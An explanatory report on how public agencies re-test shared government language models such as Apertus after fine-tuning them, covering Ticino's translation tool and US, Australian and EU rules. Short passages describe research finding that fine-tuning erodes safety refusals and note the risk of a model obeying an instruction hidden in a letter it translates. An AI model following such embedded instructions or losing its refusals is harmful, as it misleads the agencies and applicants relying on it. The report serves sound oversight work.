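# Re-testing shared government AI models after agencies fine-tune them

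## How agencies adapt a shared government model

A shared government AI model is a language model that one public body trains and releases for other public bodies to use. Switzerland, Taiwan, Singapore and Portugal each have at least one. The publisher is the body that trains, tests and releases the model, and the base model is the model it releases. An agency is any public body, such as a court, a city or a canton's computer center, that runs the base model for its own work or retrains it.

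An agency often needs a model for a narrow task, such as translating residence documents. It can fine-tune a general model for that task, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, specialized dataset. Fine-tuning usually improves the model's performance on the chosen task, but it can also change other behavior, including behavior that the publisher tested before release. Because the publisher's results describe the base model, somebody has to run a re-test, which checks whether behavior established for the base model still holds in the fine-tuned one.

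The best-documented example is Ticino, an Italian-speaking canton in southern Switzerland, whose administration translates sensitive documents with a fine-tuned version of Apertus. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, published the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025.

### What the publisher releases

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that together determine what text the model produces for a given input. Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The smaller size fits on an ordinary laptop's disk. For example, Singapore's national AI program, AI Singapore, used Apertus 8B to make *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026), which is a 16-gigabyte download. This model is a derivative, meaning a model made from a base model by fine-tuning, merging, compression or conversion.

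The weights get their values in stages, starting with pretraining. Software repeatedly feeds the model text with the next word hidden, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. Daniel Brunner, head of IT at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, illustrates this with a line from the fable of the raven and the fox. The raven sits in a tree with something in its beak, and the model has to predict the missing word, "cheese".

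Schlag (2026) reports in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* that Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 40 percent of them in languages other than English. Training the larger model took three months on 4,096 specialized processors. Hardly any agency could train a model at this scale, which is a large part of the reason for sharing one.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. Publishers add these behaviors through a further round of training called alignment training. The Apertus team did this without direct human feedback. It wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" setting out how AI models ought to behave, had several strong open models judge Apertus's answers against the charter, and trained Apertus on the judgments. The resulting refusals and other behaviors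 are stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and vocabulary, so later training can change them.

Fine-tuning also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. In *apertus-8b-deepseekv4-fr*, Maille published settings for a private fine-tune of Apertus 8B that save a checkpoint every hundred steps and keep at most three. Each checkpoint is a slightly different model, so a test result applies to the checkpoint tested and can only be presumed to hold for those saved just before or after it.

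Developers compare models by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. A publisher runs a range of them before release and normally reports the scores in a model card, a document published with the model that also states its origin, intended use and limits. Publishers store cards and weights together in a model registry, a catalogue of model versions and their metadata. Hugging Face is the best-known public registry. Its page for the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.1-4B* has one tab for the card and another for the files and their versions.

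A good model card lets outsiders trace a model's lineage, the recorded chain from a derivative back to the exact base version it came from. Maille's card names the base model, Apertus-8B-Instruct-2509, and the dataset used to fine-tune it. A card can also include a safety warning. On the card for AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, which is related to the Apertus derivative but built on a Chinese model, the developers write that it "has not been aligned for safety" and leave safety training to whoever uses it.

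### Fine-tuning, prompting and retrieval

Fine-tuning runs the machinery of training again on a far smaller scale. The agency or its contractor collects examples of inputs with the outputs it wants, and the software shifts the weights until the model produces outputs like them. In full fine-tuning every weight can move. Three ETH students, Karthikeyan, Mirlach and Neuwinger, in *Evaluating Apertus Models for Multilingual Legal Summarisation of Swiss Supreme Court Decisions*, trained Apertus 8B to write headnotes, the short summaries that precede a landmark judgment. Their fully fine-tuned version did best of the Apertus models they evaluated. (This was student work and not a project of the court.)

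A cheaper route is an adapter, a small set of added weights that the agency trains while the base weights stay fixed. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Take one such matrix, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, and the model computes with

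W + BA

in place of W (usually with a fixed scaling factor on BA). Training then adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than one percent.

An agency that adds an adapter no longer runs the model the publisher tested, even though the base file on disk is unchanged. Every answer comes from the base model and the adapter combined, and even a small adapter can change behavior substantially.

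Unlike fine-tuning, prompting and retrieval leave the model's weights unchanged. With prompting, the agency writes standing instructions, and its software places them before whatever the user types. With retrieval, the software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt so that the model can use them in its answer. An agency can replace the instructions or documents within hours, without any training.

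The public uses a deployed system that includes more than the model's weights, and the other parts can fail on their own. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. One answer gave the wrong population for Zurich. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the model was not the only cause, because the retrieval software had failed to pick the most recent source. Testing the weights alone would not have caught the retrieval failure.

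An agency that only prompts a shared model or adds retrieval to it still has to test its own system, but it can rely on the publisher's test results to describe the model itself. Once the agency fine-tunes the model, it needs evidence that those results still apply.

### The translation tool in Ticino

Employees of the canton of Ticino translate between Italian, German, French, Spanish, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages, and many of the documents are confidential. They may use online services such as DeepL, but must first remove personal details by hand where the rules require it. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026) describes how the canton's computer center, the Centro sistemi informativi, replaced this process with a tool in its own data center. Artificialy, a company in Lugano, supplied the tool. Artificialy's earlier translation tool ran on Mixtral,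 a model from the French company Mistral AI whose weights are public but whose full training data are not. The canton preferred Apertus partly because all of it is open to inspection.

Artificialy, not the canton, fine-tuned Apertus 8B. It trained the model in several stages on increasingly curated language data covering Romanian, Ukrainian and Switzerland's official languages. The last stage used manually translated examples and human feedback.

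EPFL's account omits two technical facts that matter for testing: whether Artificialy trained an adapter or all the weights, and whether it began with the pretrained weights or with Apertus-8B-Instruct, the version that had already gone through alignment training. If it began with the pretrained weights, the publisher's results on refusals never applied to Ticino's tool.

The company then compared models on its own translation benchmark. Apertus 8B scored 90 percent before fine-tuning and 94 percent after. The much larger Apertus 70B scored 92 percent without fine-tuning, and Meta's Llama Scout scored 91.4 percent. Artificialy's chief executive, Luca Gambardella, considered good benchmark results a condition for choosing Apertus.

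That is a respectable gain, and a small model that outscores one nearly nine times its size is cheaper to run in a cantonal data center. But it is hard to know how far to trust the figures. The company that built the tool also ran the test. EPFL does not report how the benchmark scores a translation or how many texts it contains, so a reader cannot judge whether a gap of two points is more than chance. There is also only one score for all languages together, so the model could average 94 and still have become worse at, say, Ukrainian. Christian Pala, an engineer at Artificialy, acknowledges in Corriere del Ticino's *Un progetto di IA utile?* (2026) that a laboratory calls 95 percent excellent, while the people who use a tool every day remember the five wrong answers.

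The main test was to come from about 100 employees who need translations daily. They were to start trying the tool within weeks of EPFL's article, and Artificialy was to incorporate their feedback where possible. It is not clear what happened next. Martin Jaggi, who co-leads Apertus, told the Swiss IT company ti&m before the summer of 2026 that the canton was already using the model "productively". But *When Privacy Meets AI* (2026), aiLights' announcement of a May 12 talk by Artificialy, still listed a review of "ongoing testing with cantonal employees".

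By July, EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) stated that Apertus "powers" the canton's translation service. In September, Artificialy told Ibrahim that the migration office benefits most. The tool is therefore very probably in use, but neither the canton nor the company appears to have published what the hundred testers found.

A translation score leaves out several risks that matter to the migration office. An asylum seeker's statement may describe torture, and the model may refuse to translate it. This is an over-refusal, meaning a refusal of a harmless request. It would be worse if the model softened the description. A letter may also contain a sentence that reads like an instruction, which the model may follow instead of translating. Finally, the model may reproduce its training texts. Schlag lists steps the Apertus team took in pretraining to prevent this, but the team took them before Artificialy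 trained the model on texts of its own.

EPFL's news article doesn't mention testing any of this, nor does it mention tests for bias, responses to harmful requests, or how the tool behaves when someone uses it for something other than translation. Some tests may have gone unreported, but translation quality is the only behavior that outsiders can compare before and after fine-tuning.

The Canton of Ticino relies on staff judgment as well as the model. Its staff guidelines, *Direttive sull'Intelligenza Artificiale (IA)*, stress knowing the technology's limits and using it critically. Such judgment helps less with translation than with most tasks, because a person who needs a document translated often cannot read the original.

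### Other public models and their users

Ticino is one of many Apertus users. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, told Ibrahim that there were at least 70 external deployments and more than a hundred derivatives. Few of those with a known public user involve an agency fine-tuning the model.

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses AI models without retraining them. *Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court* (Brunner, 2026) presents ChatTF, an internal assistant that offers staff Apertus and Meta's Llama 3.3 alongside commercial models. The software removes names from a prompt before sending it to a commercial model, but not before sending it to an open one. Staff can mark a correct answer with a thumbs up, and the court hopes to use these ratings to specialize the AI later. Brunner also sketches a planned "Swiss Justice Base Model" that would draw on court decisions and legal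 scholarship.

Zurich's use of Apertus is less clear. Jaggi counts the city among the bodies piloting the model and points to a version of ZüriCityGPT. But Liip, which makes that tool, told Ibrahim that it had not yet used Apertus in client projects because the model did not seem ready. In medicine, only the publisher has retrained the model so far. EPFL researchers used Apertus as one of the foundations for MeditronFO, a framework for building medical models. Swissinfo reported that Lausanne University Hospital would begin testing a Meditron model in May 2026, which means the hospital would be using a derivative that someone else built.

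Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council launched TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, in 2023 and released a version for commercial use in April 2024. In AI Taiwan's *Applications of Taiwan's new AI dialogue engine highlighted*, the council's head compares TAIDE to a car engine that other fields would use to "make their own cars". TAIDE was itself adapted from Meta's Llama 2, so a retrained version of TAIDE is two adaptations removed from the original weights.

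The best-known of these systems is Divine Farmer TAIDE, also called Shennong TAIDE, which answers questions about agriculture and was developed at National Chung Hsing University. The evidence suggests that the university adapted TAIDE through retrieval more than retraining. Fan Yao-chung, a computer scientist there, described a knowledge search engine that answers with citations, and credited its fuller answers to Ministry of Agriculture reports "in its database". National Chung Hsing University's *GenAI Forum* (2024) calls the system a specialized repository built on TAIDE. Neither description rules out that the university also changed the model's weights. It is also unclear whether a team at the University of Tainan changed the weights when it built a Taiwanese Hokkien and English chatbot for schoolchildren on TAIDE.

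AI Singapore changed the weights of Apertus-8B-Instruct to make a model for its SEA-LION family of Southeast Asian models. According to Featherless' *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026), it trained the model further on 6.4 million pairs of instructions and answers, in languages including Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Tamil and Burmese. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that the attraction was knowing exactly what data had gone into the original. The publicly funded program fine-tuned another country's public model to publish the result for others rather than run it inside an office. If an agency fine-tuned this model again, its version would be two rounds of changes away from the tested original.

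Portugal and South Korea are only prospective examples. Portugal launched Amália, an open model for European Portuguese, in July 2026 (Jungco, 2026, *Portugal Launches 'Amália,' an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*). No account has surfaced of an agency retraining it.

In the same month, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced a plan to fine-tune existing Korean models on security data and descriptions of software vulnerabilities. He said he aimed to apply the result first in the public sector, before the end of 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). Telecompaper's *South Korea plans sovereign cybersecurity AI model by year-end* (2026) calls the base model the country's "existing sovereign AI model". Domestic developers use state-supported computing to work on Korea's large models, so the base model may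 not belong to a public body.

That leaves Ticino as the only case found of an agency running its own fine-tuned version of another public body's model. The true number may be higher, because the count leaves out Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, and Jaggi concedes that nobody can fully track the use of an open model. There may even be an earlier case in Switzerland, where the Federal Supreme Court anonymizes judgments with a model named Legal Swiss Roberta. Brunner reports that the model raised recall, the share of the relevant passages that the software finds, from 83.76 to 92.26 percent, but does not identify who published it. For now, there is very little evidence that governments fine-tuning each other's models is an established practice.

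### Tested weights and running weights

The canton of Ticino runs different weights from the ones the publisher tested, which is a problem no matter how many others have followed its example. Schlag argues for public models because "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals". The remark is about foreign technology companies, but it applies equally to a contractor in Lugano. To improve translation, Artificialy trained the same weights that hold everything the model had learned from the charter.

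The company warned in Corriere del Ticino that a vendor can update or withdraw a model offered as a service at any time, and that a customer who had checked how the model worked must then check again. The canton hosts Apertus itself, so it decides when the model changes. But fine-tuning is also a change that calls for new checks, and the only published comparison of the canton's version with the original is the rise from 90 to 94 percent in translation.

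## Who is responsible for testing the fine-tuned model

An agency that fine-tunes a shared model needs new test results. Under the rules of the United States, Australia and the European Union, the agency is nearly always responsible for producing them, rather than the publisher. Only the Australian standard names fine-tuning as the event that moves responsibility to the agency. In the US, the duty to test depends on what the agency uses the AI for. In the EU, it also depends mainly on the use, though a few extremely large modifications would create separate duties.

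There are good reasons to make the agency responsible for testing the fine-tuned model. It chose the training data, knows what the model is for, and can stop using it. The publisher of the original model may not even know that the fine-tuned version exists. However, the publisher has the alignment specialists and test sets, which an agency such as a migration office usually lacks.

None of these rules requires an agency to run the publisher's tests on the fine-tuned model and compare the results. An agency can comply fully without knowing whether the model still refuses the requests it refused before fine-tuning. The rules don't apply to Ticino, because Switzerland is not an EU member.

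### United States

The federal rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum also known by its number, M-25-21. In it, the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructs executive agencies to share AI models with one another and to test some of them before use. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems or bind states or cities.

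Once an application is in active use, the agency must share its custom-developed code, including models and their weights, with the rest of the federal government, whether the agency developed the model or bought it. The exceptions cover legal restrictions, contracts, and identifiable risks to security, privacy or the agency's own operations. The same duty seems to apply to a fine-tuned model in active use, so an agency that retrains a shared model may have to offer its version to other agencies, which may retrain it again.

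Vought's instructions to agencies cover sharing test results less clearly than sharing weights. He tells agencies to reuse "assessments of AI performance" along with data, models and code, but the detailed clause on sharing covers only code, models and data. However, every agency must have a chief AI officer, whose tasks include ensuring that the agency properly inventories, shares and releases the data it used to test its AI. An agency that plans to fine-tune a model may find that data more useful than the old results, because it can run the same test on its own version.

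The testing duty is narrower and applies only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Vought lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including translation when the response is legally binding or the exchange directly informs an agency's decision. A US immigration office with a tool like Ticino's would probably have to start from that presumption. An official could still conclude that the tool is not high-impact, for example because caseworkers never rely on the translation alone, but would have to notify the chief AI officer in writing.

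For high-impact AI, the agency has to:

- test before deployment, and plan how to reduce the risks, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes;
- write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the model's capability and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights;
- get a review of that assessment from somebody inside the agency who took no part in development;
- obtain a signature from the person who accepts the risk;
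- keep monitoring after deployment, including for changes to the system.

An agency without access to the model may query the service and observe its outputs, or send test data to the vendor and get results back. An agency that holds the weights, such as one running Apertus in its own data center, can test the model directly.

Vought leaves the choice of tests to the agency. A translation office could measure translation quality on realistic documents, find it excellent, and fairly claim to have done its pre-deployment testing without checking refusals or leaks of training data. The independent reviewer might catch the omission, since their job is to identify concerns and gaps, but they do not have to run any tests. In a small agency, the only person qualified to judge a fine-tuned language model may well be the one who trained it.

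Vought mentions fine-tuning only in passing, when encouraging agencies that buy AI to document the source of the data used "to train, fine-tune, or operate" it. The duty to reassess a system depends on a more general term, "significant modification", which means an update to an application, or to the context of its use, that meaningfully alters the AI's impact and so makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. A change in the model's "underlying structure, or performance" can qualify.

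Fine-tuning can make a publisher's test results misleading, but this is an awkward trigger for reassessment because an agency can usually find out whether it has happened only by testing the changed model. An agency that assumes its training was harmless can skip the test that would have shown otherwise. The problem is worst for an agency that already runs the base model and fine-tunes it later, because one that fine-tunes before its first high-impact deployment has to do pre-deployment testing anyway.

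An agency may rely in part on another agency's assessment. Vought instructs agencies to reuse assessments and asks them to streamline approvals, where possible, for closely related uses with substantially similar risk profiles. But the impact assessment must address the agency's own intended purpose, the reviewer must come from within the agency, and someone must sign for this particular use. Nothing in the memorandum lets another agency's paperwork replace these steps.

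The sensible reading is that an agency can use another agency's test results as evidence but still has its own duty to test. It can rely heavily on those results if it runs the same model, with the same weights, for the same task. If it has fine-tuned the model, the earlier results are useful only as a baseline for comparison, and the memorandum does not require that comparison.

The chief AI officer may waive one or more of the practices for a specific application, but cannot delegate that power. The officer must first determine in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. A lack of money or test data alone does not justify a waiver.

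Pilot programs can be exempted more easily. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer must certify it, and people who may interact with the AI should be able to opt out where possible. The agency must still apply the usual practices where practicable. A trial with a hundred employees, like the one planned in Ticino, might well qualify. The exemption is reasonable because a pilot is a way of finding faults, but it also means real documents can pass through a fine-tuned model before anyone has tested it thoroughly.

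Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed these practices. They must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. The duty to test does not cover uses that are not high-impact, such as an internal tool that summarizes routine correspondence, even if the agency fine-tuned the model.

### Australia

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* contains the plainest statement about fine-tuning. It has 148 numbered criteria for government bodies that build, buy or use AI, and it sorts AI systems by who built them. One category covers pre-trained models that an agency runs itself, with or without prompting and retrieval. For these models, the evaluation criteria apply to the agency in full, but the data and training criteria apply only conditionally because the vendor may have done that work.

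A note to this category adds that fine-tuning would "transfer the responsibility of applying the standard from the vendor to the agency". There is no minimum amount of training, so a small adapter trained on a few hundred examples seems to count as much as a full retraining.

The note is only one sentence, though, and leaves much unspecified. Read literally, it would make the agency responsible for the data and training of the whole model, including pretraining, which the agency had no part in. An agency could attempt that with a fully open model such as Apertus, but not with most others. More plausibly, the agency is responsible for the training it added and for evaluating the result. It is also unclear from the note how much of the vendor's evidence the agency may keep using.

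The standard covers sharing between public bodies, although the word "vendor" fits a company better than a public publisher. One required criterion deals with reusing "existing agency models", and the current web edition, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI technical standard*, includes the reuse of AI assets for new or changed purposes in its scope. Agencies that adopt the standard remain accountable for meeting it even when they hire a contractor. If these rules applied in Ticino, the canton would be responsible for the fine-tuning that Artificialy carried out.

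An agency must satisfy every "required" criterion to meet the standard and should implement the "recommended" ones. For testing a fine-tuned model, the division looks like this:

| Test or practice | Status |
|---|---|
| Keep training data separate from validation and test data | Required |
| Measure performance against metrics set in advance, including fairness and bias | Required |
| Try incorrect or harmful inputs | Required |
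| Test reliability over long periods, in unusual cases and under extreme conditions | Required |
| Check for well-known security vulnerabilities | Required |
| Have a diverse group of users try realistic scenarios | Required |
| Test periodically after deployment | Required |
| Define how to measure test coverage and ensure that testing is adequate | Recommended |
| Attack the system on purpose (red-team testing) | Recommended |
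| Compare the changed system with its earlier version (regression testing) | Recommended |

This list is much more specific than anything in the US memorandum. An Australian agency that measured only translation quality would not meet the standard, which also requires trying harmful inputs and checking for bias. The explanatory notes suggest some independence between testers and developers, which Artificialy's benchmark in Ticino lacked.

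The last line of the table, regression testing, matters most after fine-tuning because it checks whether a change has broken something that worked before, as a re-test does. According to the standard's introduction to evaluation, AI needs more regression testing than ordinary software because a small change in parameters can have large effects. The introduction says agencies "need to conduct more robust regression testing", but the criterion itself is only recommended. The suggested methods include running two versions on the same historical data and checking for any loss of accuracy or fairness.

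The notes to a required criterion on defining test criteria propose testing against a reference system, which could be an earlier version. But explanatory notes are not mandatory unless the standard specifies otherwise. An agency could therefore pass its harmful-input tests, meet every other required criterion, and never learn that the base model had refused twice as many of the same requests.

None of the 148 criteria creates a waiver like the American one. An agency can skip a recommended test without a formal exemption, and the whole standard is only guidance for early experiments, proofs of concept and pilots. The obligations also apply only to agencies that have adopted the standard.

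### European Union: modifying a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2026, treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model, such as Apertus, can perform a wide range of tasks. A system, such as a translation tool, is a product built around a model. Many of the Act's duties fall on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name. A public authority can be a provider, so an agency that fine-tunes a model might become the provider of a model, a system, or both.

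The Act does not specify when somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the European Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Commission explicitly counts fine-tuning as a modification. Its indicator of significant change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

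For large language models of the usual design, the Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. (The 6 reflects about two operations per weight to process a token and four to work out the adjustments.) For Apertus 8B and its 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

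A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Now suppose that an agency fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, which would be a large collection of official documents:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

The agency is below the threshold by a factor of 50,000. One Nvidia H100 processor running at half its peak speed, as the Commission assumes in one of its examples, would finish this fine-tuning in under three hours. The same processor would need about 15 years to reach the threshold.

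Since full fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights, the threshold is a third of the original training tokens, or 5 trillion. Even AI Singapore's retraining of Apertus falls far short. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per pair, one pass through its 6.4 million training pairs would have used 6.4 billion tokens, about 1/800 of the threshold.

A modifier who cannot find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. For models without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. That is lower than the Apertus threshold, but still almost 7,000 times the computation used by the agency in the example.

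The European Commission chose computing as the criterion because it is fairly simple to estimate and grows with both the size of the model and the amount of training data. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* presents this as a deliberate choice, with modifiers becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances" so that most developers can build on existing models without heavy paperwork.

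The threshold is defensible as a rule about paperwork, but it is close to useless for deciding whether an agency needs to re-test, because it measures how much training took place rather than how the training changed the model. An agency should not assume that the publisher's results still hold just because its fine-tuning fell below the threshold.

The one-third threshold is also somewhat uncertain legally. Under the guidelines, the test is significant change, and one third is only "indicative", but the FAQ treats one third as the dividing line. Neither document is binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Still, the Commission seems very unlikely to treat the agency as the provider of a new model after an ordinary fine-tune like the one above.

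Crossing the threshold would not add much testing either. The new provider would have to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the added training data. The documentation must describe the testing process and evaluation results, but only for the modification. The Act requires model evaluations and adversarial tests only for models with systemic risk, which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. By the same formula, training Apertus 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below that level.

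An agency cannot avoid provider status simply by keeping its version in-house. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if an organization uses it internally for processes that affect people's rights or are essential to a service for others. Hiring a contractor would not necessarily help either, because an organization that has another party develop a model and then places it on the market is the provider.

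The exemption for open models matters more in practice. Publishers of general-purpose models normally have to give documentation to anyone who builds systems on those models. They are exempt if the model has no systemic risk, its license is free and open-source, and its weights and certain technical information are public. An agency that builds on an open model may therefore have no legal claim to documentation of the model's limits, and has to rely on what the publisher chooses to release. A publisher could release far less than Apertus's developers did and still be exempt.

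### European Union: high-risk systems and remaining duties

For an agency below the threshold, the important duties are those that apply to the system. According to the Commission's guidelines, anyone who integrates another party's model into a system and puts that system into service in the EU may be the system's provider. A ministry that builds an asylum tool on Apertus could therefore be responsible for the tool as its provider, even if the ministry never changed the model's weights.

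If the tool is high-risk, the ministry has to meet the Act's requirements for such systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive areas, including asylum and access to public benefits, in which systems can count as high-risk, though not every tool used in those areas does. An office that translates letters just for information has a better argument that its tool is not high-risk than one whose translations are used directly in asylum decisions.

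An agency can also start with a finished system that someone else built, which normally makes the agency a "deployer" with lighter duties than the provider. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists three ways a deployer takes on provider-level obligations: putting its own brand on the system, substantially modifying it, or repurposing it for a high-risk use. The list does not name fine-tuning, which would have to amount to a substantial modification or accompany a change of purpose. The fraction of original computing is no guide here, because the Commission devised that measure for models, not systems.

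These duties are not in force yet because the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, postponed them. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone systems in the Annex III areas, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Most government uses of a language model would fall under the earlier date.

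One reason for the delay was that most of the technical standards telling providers how to comply were unfinished. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that only one had appeared by then, on quality management for organizations that provide AI systems. The rest were still in development, so an agency that wants to prepare its tests early has no finished EU standard to follow for them.

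The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Apertus came out in September 2025, so it gets no grace period. The Act covers its Swiss developers because it applies to providers outside the EU that place a model on the EU market.

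Today, an EU agency that has fine-tuned Apertus on a modest dataset must still not use the model for practices that the Act prohibits, and it must follow the transparency rules that apply to its system, many of which took effect in August 2026. It must also see to the AI literacy of its staff. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) confirms that this duty still applies to both providers and deployers. Data protection and liability law apply separately, and the Commission's guidelines do not affect them.

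None of this requires testing the fine-tuned model. That will change for high-risk systems in December 2027, when providers will have to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Even then, an agency could show that its system is good enough for its purpose without knowing how its model differs from the base. The Commission's guidance has no equivalent of the American chief AI officer's waiver, so an agency that wants to avoid a provider's duties has to argue that it is not a provider or that its system is not high-risk.

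### The terms of use for Apertus

The publisher can also shift responsibility by contract. Apertus came with an open-source license, Apache 2.0, and a separate acceptable use policy. *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's discussion forum, quotes several clauses of the policy that place risks on the user.

The most far-reaching term is an indemnity, under which users of Apertus agree to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" ETH Zurich and EPFL against third-party claims arising from that use. If an applicant sued the two universities over a mistranslated asylum statement, the universities could ask the agency to cover the cost. The quoted clause does not distinguish between faults the agency introduced by fine-tuning and faults already in the base model, so an agency that accepts it takes on the financial risk of both. Whether a court would enforce such a promise against a public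 body depends on national law.

Another clause makes the user an "independent controller" of personal data. In data protection law, a controller decides why and how to process personal data and must answer to the people concerned. "Independent" means that the agency holds this role by itself, not jointly with the universities. If the model produces a real person's private details, the agency cannot simply refer the complaint to the publisher.

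The publisher promises to supply a file of hash values, which are short codes computed from pieces of text, based on the deletion requests it has received. An agency can use the file as a filter, comparing it with the model's output and removing any personal data that match. The policy strongly advises agencies to download and apply the filter every six months.

This filter reflects deletion requests that people sent to the developers of Apertus, so it does not cover people who appear only in an agency's own training documents. An agency that fine-tunes on case files needs its own way to handle deletion requests, and it should test whether the model repeats text from those files.

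The clauses may not apply to everyone who receives the model. One participant in the *Apertus* thread argues that somebody who receives an unmodified copy from a redistributor under Apache 2.0 has to comply only with that license, not with the use policy. If that is right, an agency that gets its weights from a contractor may not be bound by the indemnity, but it may also never hear about the filter. The same could happen with a fine-tuned copy. An agency should find out who accepted the policy, and state in its contract who updates the filter and who pays for claims.

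The quoted clauses do not require testing, but they give the agency a strong financial reason to test, since it may have to pay for failures that testing would have caught. The table lists these terms beside the public rules.

| Regime | Responsible party | Trigger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, M-25-21 | The agency that uses the AI | High-impact use; reassessment after a "significant modification" | Fine-tuning is only implied as a trigger, the agency chooses the tests, and other uses carry no testing duty |
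| Australia, AI technical standard | The agency, including when a contractor does the work | Fine-tuning, by name | Comparison with the earlier version is only recommended |
| EU, general-purpose models | Whoever modifies the model | Significant change, indicated by more than a third of the original computing | Ordinary fine-tuning is thousands of times too small, and the duties are mainly documentation |
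| EU, high-risk systems | The system's provider, often the agency that builds it | High-risk use; rebranding, substantial modification or repurposing of an existing system | Duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028, and most standards are unfinished |
| Apertus use policy | The user who accepts it | Any use of the model | It assigns claims and data protection duties but no testing, and may not bind later recipients |

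## How fine-tuning changes behavior that was already tested

An agency can follow the American, Australian or European rules without comparing its fine-tuned model with the original. This matters because fine-tuning often changes a model's behavior beyond the task in the training data. For example, models fine-tuned on harmless data have answered harmful requests that they used to refuse.

Drift is the difference in behavior between a base model and its derivative, measured on the same test under the same settings. Its size varies widely. In one experiment, the share of harmful answers rose from almost zero to 16 percent, while in others it barely changed or fell. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict drift from the training data, so an agency has to measure it.

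### Why training on one task affects others

Suppose an agency fine-tunes a model to translate letters from Romanian into Italian. As in pretraining, the software compares the model's predicted words with the correct ones, which here come from a reference translation, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of letters. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and an epoch is one pass through all the examples.

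Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal of this process as a formula. Slightly simplified, the software looks for the change in weights, Δθ, that minimizes

−Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the weights of the tested model, uᵢ for an input such as a Romanian letter, and aᵢ for the answer the agency wants. The sum includes only the agency's own examples. If a change in the weights improves the translations but also makes the model explain how to forge a residence permit when asked, the sum still gets smaller and the software keeps the change.

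Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals because the weights behind them also seem to have other uses. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe et al. (2026) looked for a separation between safety and other behavior in five open models from the Llama and Qwen families and did not find one. The parts of the models that strengthened safe behavior also strengthened useful behavior, and harmful and harmless prompts activated overlapping parts. Starting training in a harmless direction gives little protection. According to Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, updates that initially avoid the directions that matter for safety move into them as training continues.

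The old behavior may survive fine-tuning in a weaker form. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* presents evidence that it shifts safety behavior to less influential parts of the model rather than erasing it, which would make some repair possible.

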